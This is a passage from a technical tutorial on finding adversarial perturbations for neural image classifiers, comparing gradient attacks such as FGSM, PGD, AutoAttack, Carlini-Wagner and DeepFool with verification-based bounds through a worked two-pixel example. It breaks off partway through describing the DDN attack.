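# Finding image perturbations that make neural networks fail: gradient search and mixed-integer programming

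## Small perturbations, classifiers and what a test must find

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and very small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels of a correctly classified photograph can often make them return a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers look for adversarial examples in two main ways. Gradient search follows the slope of the network's output towards a wrong answer. It is fast but can miss failures that exist. Mixed-integer programming rewrites the network as linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a general-purpose solver then looks for a solution. The solver can also prove that no failure exists, provided the network is small enough for it to finish.

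Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. They also added random noise to images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but about half of the images still received the right label. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, aimed at one particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise is therefore a poor test. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single step computed from the gradient was often enough to make a network misclassify an image.

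Proofs came more slowly. Until 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, some with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The verifier introduced in that paper handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units. For image classifiers, *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) had proposed an exhaustive search over a grid of points around the image. Katz and colleagues objected that the resulting guarantee holds only if the grid faithfully represents the continuous region between its points. Late in 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) extended the integer approach to much larger image classifiers. Networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, according to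 *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

### Images, scores and the margin

A neural network takes an image as a list of n numbers. For a greyscale image of h by w pixels, n is hw. For a colour image it is 3hw, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so the image becomes a vector x in [0,1]^n and the smallest step between stored values is 1/255. The value of n is 784 for MNIST, 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes) and commonly 150,528 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

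The network transforms this vector layer by layer. A typical layer takes a vector v and computes ReLU(Wv + b), where training has fixed the weights W and biases b, and ReLU(s) = max(0, s) acts on each entry. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score f_i(x) for each class i. The label is the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, which preserves their order and therefore the label. Each ReLU either passes its input through or returns zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two cases, the scores are a linear function of the pixels. When one switches, the linear function changes. Such a network is therefore piecewise linear, and the integer encoding depends on this property.

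Let y be the correct class. The margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over i ≠ y of f_i(x),

the score of the right class minus the best score among the wrong ones. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Its gradient with respect to the input is a vector of n numbers, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the margin changes when that value alone moves. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image moves, but the same procedure, backpropagation, computes the whole vector in one backward pass through the network. That is why gradient search is cheap.

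### How small is small

A perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x between the altered image and the original. Researchers commonly measure its size with one of four norms, and a perturbation that is small in one norm can be large in another. The table compares two changes to a CIFAR-10 image. One changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, and the other changes a single value from 0 to 1.

| Norm | What it measures | All values moved by 8/255 | One value moved by 1 |
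|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 3,072 | 1 |

Researchers count ℓ0 in different ways. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a colour pixel once no matter how many of its three values change, which gives smaller numbers than counting each changed value.

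The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size a test allows. Salvatore and colleagues describe 8/255 in ℓ∞ as the most common choice for CIFAR images. This lets a stored value of 100 become any integer from 92 to 108. Each value has 17 possibilities (fewer near 0 or 255), so an image with 3,072 values has too many allowed versions to check one by one (up to 17^3,072, a number with 3,780 digits).

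A classifier has no written specification; it is supposed to agree with a human viewer. Testing within any budget ε replaces this vague requirement with the assumption that every image in the neighbourhood deserves the same label. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and let the user choose the neighbourhood. How large it can be depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on MNIST, where each pixel is roughly either ink or no ink and people can still read the perturbed digits. On ImageNet they used 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record after their network's rescaling. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the norms matches human perception perfectly.

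### Two questions about one image

Given a network, a correctly classified image x and a norm, a test can fix the budget and ask whether the network fails anywhere inside it:

Is there an x′ in [0,1]^n with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and m(x′) < 0?

Or it can ask how far away the nearest failure is. This distance is the minimum distortion:

d(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ in [0,1]^n with m(x′) < 0.

(Strictly, d(x) is the distance at which failures begin, since the margin at that exact distance may be zero.)

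Verifiers today mostly face the fixed-budget question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which a typical task consists of one network, one image, one ε and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for either a correct proof that no failure exists or a valid failure, earns nothing for running out of time or giving up, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the image from the tool that reports a failure, because anyone can check it by running the network on it, which is quicker than checking a proof.

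Repeatedly answering the fixed-budget question at different budgets gives an estimate of the distance d(x). An adversarial example allowed at one budget is allowed at every larger one, so as ε grows the answer changes from "no" to "yes" only once, at d(x), and binary search can locate that point. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for MNIST digits in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They set δ_min to 0 and δ_max to the distance of an adversarial example already found by gradient search, then called the Reluplex verifier repeatedly at distances in between. They lowered δ_max when Reluplex returned an adversarial example and raised δ_min when it proved that there was none. They stopped once the gap was below 0.001, which takes eight calls from a starting gap of 0.2.

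In Katz and colleagues' tests on an aircraft network, the verifier found a failure within 0.05 of one input and proved that there was none within 0.025, so the minimum distortion lies between those two values. Some calls take much longer than others. At another input, proving that there was no failure within 0.01 took 6 seconds, but proving it for 0.1 took about four hours. A good starting example from an attack helps because the verifier then doesn't have to check needlessly large distances.

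Knowing an image's minimum distortion also answers the fixed-budget question for every ε. For a test set, we can plot the share of images whose minimum distortion exceeds ε as a function of ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve because two networks' curves can cross, so their ranking may change with the budget. When they varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defended networks moved at least five places in the ranking.

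Both questions come in an untargeted form, which accepts any wrong label, and a targeted form, which accepts only one chosen in advance. The untargeted minimum distortion is the smallest of the targeted minimums, so a targeted search needs at least as much distortion and usually more. On MNIST, with nine wrong classes, a tester can run all nine targeted searches and keep the closest result. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 of them to save time. They also reported results separately for the easiest, average and hardest targets. Distances from different papers are hard to compare without knowing which of these they refer to. Some attacks combine the two forms. Scionis and colleagues, for example, allow a search to steer towards a chosen class while accepting any misclassification it finds on the way.

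### Bounds from above and below

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion d(x). If an attack finds one at distance 0.04, d(x) is at most 0.04, and it may be smaller because the attack may have missed a closer one. A verifier gives a lower bound of 0.03 if it proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance. An attack that finds nothing gives no bound, however long it ran.

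Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Testers can rarely compute it exactly, so they report an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is empirical robust accuracy, the share of images on which an attack found no failure. It can be too high because the attack may have missed failures. The lower bound is certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proved that no failure exists.

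A recent network shows how the two fit together. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with later verification in mind and tested it at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. For the empirical figure they used AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Per 10,000 images the results work out as follows:

| Outcome | Images |
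|---|---|
| wrong before any perturbation | 2,079 |
| right at first, but AutoAttack found a failure | 1,082 |
| AutoAttack found no failure and the verifier gave no proof | 331 |
| proved free of failures | 6,508 |

The robust accuracy of this network therefore lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. The same work used a second network as this one's teacher. Under AutoAttack the teacher kept 72.41% accuracy, more than the student, but Melis and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero after the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, but on this evidence the teacher may be either more robust than the student or much less robust.

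A wide gap may therefore come from the tools. A weak attack leaves the upper figure too high, and a loose verifier makes the lower figure too low because, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) points out, it fails to certify images that are in fact robust. One tool is enough only at the extremes. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack at 8/255. An attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the network's robust accuracy must be 0% and a verifier is unnecessary.

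The lower figure can be trusted only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies a false claim. A verifier is complete if it also settles every case when given enough time. As Tjeng and colleagues explain, a complete verifier analyzes exactly the set of scores that perturbed versions of an image can reach, while an incomplete one analyzes a larger, simpler set that contains it. An incomplete verifier may therefore fail to certify a robust image because of scores that no allowed perturbation produces. A complete verifier also leaves cases open under a time limit, but more time lets it settle more of them.

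### A network with two pixels

All of this fits into a network small enough to work through by hand. Its images have two pixels, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1. It has one hidden layer with two ReLUs, and its margin is

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.1).

At the image under test, x0 = (0.5, 0.5), the first ReLU receives 0.2 and outputs 0.2, while the second receives −0.1 and outputs zero. The margin is therefore m(x0) = 0.1 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.3, and the network classifies x0 correctly. If both pixels are brightened to 0.65, the first ReLU still outputs 0.2, but the second receives 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2. The margin becomes 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the network misclassifies (0.65, 0.65).

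This perturbation measures 0.15 in ℓ∞, about 0.21 in ℓ2, 0.3 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ0, and each number is an upper bound on the minimum distortion in its norm. A lower bound in ℓ∞ is also easy to find. If neither pixel moves by more than 0.05, x1 + x2 is at most 1.1 and the second ReLU returns zero. The first ReLU never returns less than zero, so the margin is at least 0.1 and no adversarial example exists within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05. The minimum ℓ∞ distortion of x0 is therefore between 0.05 and 0.15, and a binary search would try 0.10 next.

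## Gradient search within a fixed perturbation budget

Searching for an adversarial example at a fixed budget ε means minimising the margin over all images within ε of x and checking whether the minimum is negative. The approach that needs the least computation is to follow the margin's gradient downhill from x as far as the budget allows.

### One step

Write g for the gradient of the margin at x. For a small perturbation δ,

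m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g_1δ_1 + … + g_nδ_n.

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δ_i take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so we can minimise the sum one term at a time. The term g_iδ_i is lowest at δ_i = −ε if g_i is positive and at δ_i = +ε if g_i is negative. Either way it equals −ε|g_i|. The best perturbation for the linearised margin is therefore

δ = −ε · sign(g),

and it lowers the margin by ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Every pixel value with a non-zero slope moves the full distance, however gentle the slope.

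Goodfellow and colleagues derived this step for the loss J that training minimises. An attacker wants to raise the loss, so the minus becomes a plus: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)). They called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

Tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a network's score. Suppose a score changes at an average rate of 0.01 per unit of pixel value. Moving one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 then changes the score by about 0.0003, while moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, each in its worst direction, changes it by 0.96. If the directions are random, most of the contributions cancel. With equal slopes, the typical change is then only 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of about 55, the square root of 3,072. This is why heavy random noise does so little harm. At ImageNet size, with 150,528 values, the same average slope and ε would give a worst-case change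 of 47, although slopes may well be smaller in networks with larger inputs.

For a linear model the approximation is exact, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. It also worked on neural networks, where the approximation is not exact. At the same budget, a maxout network (whose units are piecewise linear, like ReLUs) misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

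Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks fail because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by following the network's output along straight lines from an image x. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces, and the network was much less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The gradient at x can therefore be a poor predictor of the network's output after a large step.

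Taking several shorter steps and recomputing the gradient each time fools the attacked network much more often than taking one full step. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, at ε = 16/255. One full step fooled it on 49.2% of 1,000 images, and ten steps of a tenth the size fooled it on 99.6%. When they showed the same altered images to seven other undefended networks, the one-step versions fooled all seven more often (54.6% against 36.5% on one of them). The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to the network under attack, which isn't a drawback when that is the network being tested.

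### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of the many-step search. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Add an independent random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Add α · sign(gradient), where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Project: move any value that has left the interval from x_i − ε to x_i + ε back to the nearer end, and do the same for the range from 0 to 1.
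5. Run the network. Stop if the label is wrong; otherwise go back to line 2, up to a fixed number of steps.
6. If the run fails, restart from a new random point. The image counts as a failure if any run succeeds.

In line 4, clipping each value separately gives the nearest allowed point because the allowed set is a box. For an ℓ2 budget, the allowed set is a ball. The best step under a linear approximation then follows the gradient divided by its Euclidean length, so pixels with larger gradients change more. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, lists the one-step version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method. After each step, the attack shrinks the perturbation to length ε if it is longer, then clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping never moves a value further from the original, so the result stays within the budget. An ℓ2 budget of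 0.5, common for CIFAR-10, allows a change of about 2.3/255 per value if the perturbation is spread evenly.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to test networks and to train them. Their method, adversarial training, replaces the training images with adversarial versions that the attack generates afresh as training goes on. They then attacked the resulting MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with increasing effort:

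| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Their CIFAR-10 network, at ε = 8/255, kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

Extra steps may help partly because they let the attack move pixel values farther. The MNIST attack used a step size of 0.01, so 40 steps cover at most 0.4, but the box is 0.6 wide. A pixel value that starts near one edge cannot reach the other. On CIFAR-10, 7 steps of 2/255 cover at most 14/255 of a box 16/255 wide. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, enough to cross the box two and a half times, with three random restarts.

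Restarts matter if different starting points lead to different results. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, but conceded that isolated peaks might exist. The experiment is weak evidence against such peaks, because it would probably miss a peak reached from fewer than one in 100,000 starting points.

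### The search on two pixels

The two-pixel network has a failure that the gradient at x0 gives no hint of. Its margin is

m(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.1),

and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 around x0 = (0.5, 0.5) allows each pixel to range from 0.35 to 0.65. At x0 the first ReLU is on and the second is off, so the gradient of the margin is (1, −1). The full step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which leads to (0.35, 0.65). The linear approximation predicts a fall of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3, to a margin of exactly zero. But the first ReLU switches off on the way, and the margin stops at 0.1. Both ReLUs now output zero, the gradient is (0, 0), and the search cannot move. Smaller steps don't help. With α = 0.0375 the search stops after three steps at (0.3875, 0.6125), also with a margin of 0.1.

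The failure at (0.65, 0.65) is at another corner of the same box. Brightening both pixels together leaves the margin at 0.3 until their sum passes 1.1, and then the margin starts to fall. Its slope in that direction is therefore zero at x0.

A random start can get past this if it lands where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.1. Both ReLUs are on there and the gradient is (−1, −3), so each step brightens both pixels until the search reaches the corner at (0.65, 0.65), where the margin is −0.1. Any other start fails because the gradient there is (1, −1) or zero. If it is zero, the search does not move. Otherwise, each step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by the same amount, so their sum stays constant until one of them reaches the edge of the box. If the second pixel reaches 0.65 first, the sum then falls. If the first pixel reaches 0.35 first, the sum can rise, but to no more than 1.

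The successful starts form a triangle with two sides of length 0.2, so its area is 0.02. The box has an area of 0.09, so each start succeeds with probability 2/9. Ten starts all fail with probability (7/9)^10, or about 8%, so ten starts find the failure about 92% of the time. Reaching 99% takes 19 starts.

Gradient steps still help here. The images that the network misclassifies fill 1/54 of the box, so ten random guesses without gradient steps would find one only 17% of the time.

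### Which loss to follow

With two classes, the choice of loss hardly matters. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is then log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. It rises whenever the margin falls, so following the signs of its gradient gives the same steps as lowering the margin directly. With more classes, the two losses can give different steps. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Raising cross-entropy lowers p_y, but the predicted label changes only when another class becomes more probable than the correct one.

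Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255. From the ten scores they list, we can work out three losses:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| highest probability of a wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| margin loss | −0.40 | 0.50 |
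| difference-of-logits ratio | −0.36 | 0.13 |

Version A has the higher cross-entropy, but only version B fools the network. For each of three adversarially trained networks, Liu and colleagues found roughly 170 to 215 test images on which PGD with cross-entropy failed but another attack succeeded. On average, PGD reached a higher loss on these images than the other attack did.

The margin loss is −m(x), so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Carlini and Wagner introduced it as an attack loss, and many papers call it the CW loss.

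Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which comes from computer arithmetic. Its gradient is

−(1 − p_y)∇f_y + Σ p_i∇f_i,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network is very confident, 1 − p_y and every p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Take version A and multiply all ten scores by 100. No label changes, but the margin becomes 40.2, and the strongest wrong class now has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^(−18). A 32-bit number cannot represent a probability that close to 1, so the computer stores p_y as exactly 1 and the loss as exactly 0.

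The gradient vanishes in stages. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains that standard software computes the wrong-class probabilities without adding them to 1, so they stay nonzero long after 1 − p_y has rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 − p_y rounds to zero at a margin of about 17, while the wrong-class probabilities last until somewhere near 100. Between those margins, the gradient still raises the wrong scores but no longer lowers the right one, so even its signs can be wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) traces the weakness of cross-entropy attacks to such rounding and underflow, and proposes a loss that rescales the scores to keep the errors small.

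Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, met this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the scores by a constant, which never changes a label, was enough to make the attack work much better. Since the margin loss also depends on the scale of the scores, they proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR; logits are the raw scores):

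DLR = (max over i ≠ y of f_i − f_y) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by 100, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves this ratio unchanged, so it stays at −0.36 for version A. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to the two-pixel network.

### Choosing the step size automatically

PGD's result depends on α, and the best value differs between networks. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD removes the choice. It starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the box, and reviews progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step size if either condition holds:

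- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving its step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. It therefore explores the whole box early on and later refines the most promising place. Each update carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly. The user chooses only the number of steps.

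Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks with ℓ∞ defences. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR, but the average gains were small. Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy to 54.00% with cross-entropy, compared with 54.84% for the strongest fixed-step version, and to 49.46% with the margin loss, compared with 50.42%. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss thus lowered average accuracy by more than four points, while changing the step rule lowered it by about one. Auto-PGD with DLR gave the lowest average, 48.53%. The main reason to prefer DLR is that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse on a single network and never more than 5 points better. For ℓ2 defences the choice of loss made little difference.

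A better loss may make these attacks more successful. Liu and colleagues' attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then switches to a loss that favours the strongest wrong class over the others. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 58.79% of images, compared with 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 56.55% for PGD. Against three other defences, it beat Auto-PGD by about five percentage points.

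### AutoAttack

No single search is strongest on every network, so Croce and Hein combined four into a fixed package, AutoAttack, with no settings to tune. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The table gives the accuracy that each part left on two networks by Mądry and colleagues, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST at 0.3:

| Part | Effort per image | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
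| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) | 100 steps towards each of 9 classes | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| all four together | | 44.04% | 88.50% |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. FAB, which comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. AutoAttack uses the targeted form of FAB because the untargeted form needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes and uses only the network's scores to decide which to keep, so it can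 still work where gradients are useless. It is by far the weakest of AutoAttack's attacks on this CIFAR-10 network and the strongest on MNIST.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. Accuracy was lower than the defence's own paper had reported in all but one case, and more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 cases. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

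In 2026 AutoAttack is the usual test of robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench, the main public ranking of defended networks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Researchers also use the results of its individual attacks as a diagnostic. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks that Square Attack does worse than the three gradient-based attacks, because the reverse can mean that the gradients are unreliable. The MNIST column above shows that a network can fail this check even when its defence has held up well.

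Some results reported as AutoAttack come from a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images to save computing time. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. The choice of software library can change results far more. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of all the attacks tested, and on CIFAR-10 Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another.

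AutoAttack can also misjudge defences that add dummy classes to the network's outputs, so that perturbed images can be assigned to them without causing a wrong final answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) deals with these defences. AutoAttack counts a success when any class outscores the correct one, so it counts an image pushed into a dummy class even if the final answer is not wrong.

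Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the true worst case. Users also cannot set in advance how much computation it will use. Under ℓ∞ budgets, the researchers measured from 192 passes through the network per image, for a network that failed on every image, to 6,691 for one that kept 67.8% accuracy. They built rival packages from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, instead of working at a fixed budget, and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 networks at its usual budgets. AutoAttack left accuracy an average of 0.2 points lower under ℓ∞, but the rival packages left it 1.5 points lower under ℓ2.

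## Gradient search for the smallest perturbation

A search within a fixed budget can clip any step that leaves the box back into it. A search for the smallest perturbation must instead make the margin negative, meaning that the network misclassifies the image. Clipping cannot enforce this because the misclassified images form no simple shape. For this reason, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, call minimising the perturbation the harder problem. But a single run of the minimising search over the test images gives the accuracy under attack at every budget.

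In the two-pixel network, the minimum ℓ∞ distortion of x0 = (0.5, 0.5) is 0.125. Brightening both pixels by t gives a margin of 0.5 − 4t once t exceeds 0.05. The margin reaches zero at t = 0.125, which is the point (0.625, 0.625). A good search should end just beyond that point.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty. For a chosen target class they minimised

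c·‖x′ − x‖ + loss(x′)

over images in [0,1]^n, where the loss is small if the network returns the target class. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that can keep each variable within bounds, and searched over the constant c. This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex. For neural networks it gives an approximation.

Carlini and Wagner moved the constant to the other term and chose a different loss. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

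‖x′ − x‖² + c·h(x′), where h(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ).

With κ = 0, h drops to zero as soon as the target class wins. From then on only the size term acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original. A positive κ makes the target class win by at least that much. The attack runs as follows:

1. Write each pixel value as x′_i = (tanh(w_i) + 1)/2. Any real number w_i gives a value between 0 and 1, so the search needs no clipping.
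2. Pick a value of c and minimise over w with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.
3. If the result is adversarial, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
4. Repeat as a binary search, and return the closest adversarial example from all values of c.

A pixel value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w_i. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) therefore multiplies by a constant that keeps the values away from 0 and 1. The change of variables made little difference. On MNIST, with random target classes, Carlini and Wagner measured an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47 with it and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

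The constant c matters more. If it is too small, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the first steps move the image toward the wrong label without limiting the distance. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values gave larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a distance within 5% of the best one found, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. Rony and colleagues recorded the best constant for many MNIST images and found values from 2^(−11) to 2^5, a 65,536-fold range, so each image needs its own search. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image.

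Cross-entropy works poorly here because no single value of c suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2^(−20) near the original image and 2^(−1) at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore about 500,000 times too large by the end. The adversarial examples found with cross-entropy were at an average distance of 4.35 from the original images, a quarter farther than those found with the score difference.

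In the two-pixel network, whether the search succeeds depends on its starting point and on c. Write δ1 and δ2 for the changes to the two pixels. From x0, the search stays on the line x1 + x2 = 1, as PGD did, and no value of c helps because the margin never falls below 0.1 on that line. If the search starts where both ReLUs are on, the margin is 0.5 − δ1 − 3δ2. For c below 0.1, the penalised minimum is a correctly classified image. For c of 0.1 or more, it is at (0.55, 0.65), where the margin reaches zero at an ℓ2 distance of 0.158, the true minimum distance. Carlini and Wagner also recommend several random starts, drawn from a ball whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far.

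Minimal perturbations can be so small that rounding to stored pixel values undoes them. Carlini and Wagner repaired such images by changing one value at a time until the network failed again, and this always worked. On one ImageNet network, they caused errors by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. They also attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and succeeded on every image.

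### Stepping to the nearest linear boundary

If the network were linear, the distance to the nearest wrong answer would follow from one division. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply that formula repeatedly. For each wrong class i, DeepFool computes

(f_y − f_i) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_i‖,

the score gap divided by the rate at which a perturbation can close it. The norm in the denominator is Euclidean for ℓ2 perturbations and ℓ1 for ℓ∞ perturbations, for the same reason that FGSM lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest result, moves the image that far, and recomputes everything at the new point until the label changes. The steps tend to land exactly on the boundary, so a final multiplication by 1.02 pushes the image across.

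DeepFool has no constant to tune, and a few gradients per class are often enough. On a CIFAR-10 network, its average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length and took 1.1 seconds to find. The method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations averaging 2.4%. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with ε set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

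DeepFool stalls on the two-pixel network. At x0 the estimated ℓ∞ distance is 0.3/2 = 0.15, so the first step leads to (0.35, 0.65), the corner where the one-step search also ended. The gradient there is zero, so the next step would divide by zero. The search doesn't prove that 0.15 is an upper bound, because it found no adversarial example, and 0.15 isn't a lower bound, because the true minimum is 0.125. A linear estimate is reliable only if no ReLU switches on the way to the boundary and no other direction leads to a nearer failure.

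### Adjusting the radius during the search

Rony and colleagues avoid the penalty constant by keeping the perturbation at a definite radius and changing that radius as they go. Their attack is called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN). In each iteration it does the following:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy.
2. Multiply the radius by 1 − γ if the current image is adversarial, and by 1 + γ if it is not.
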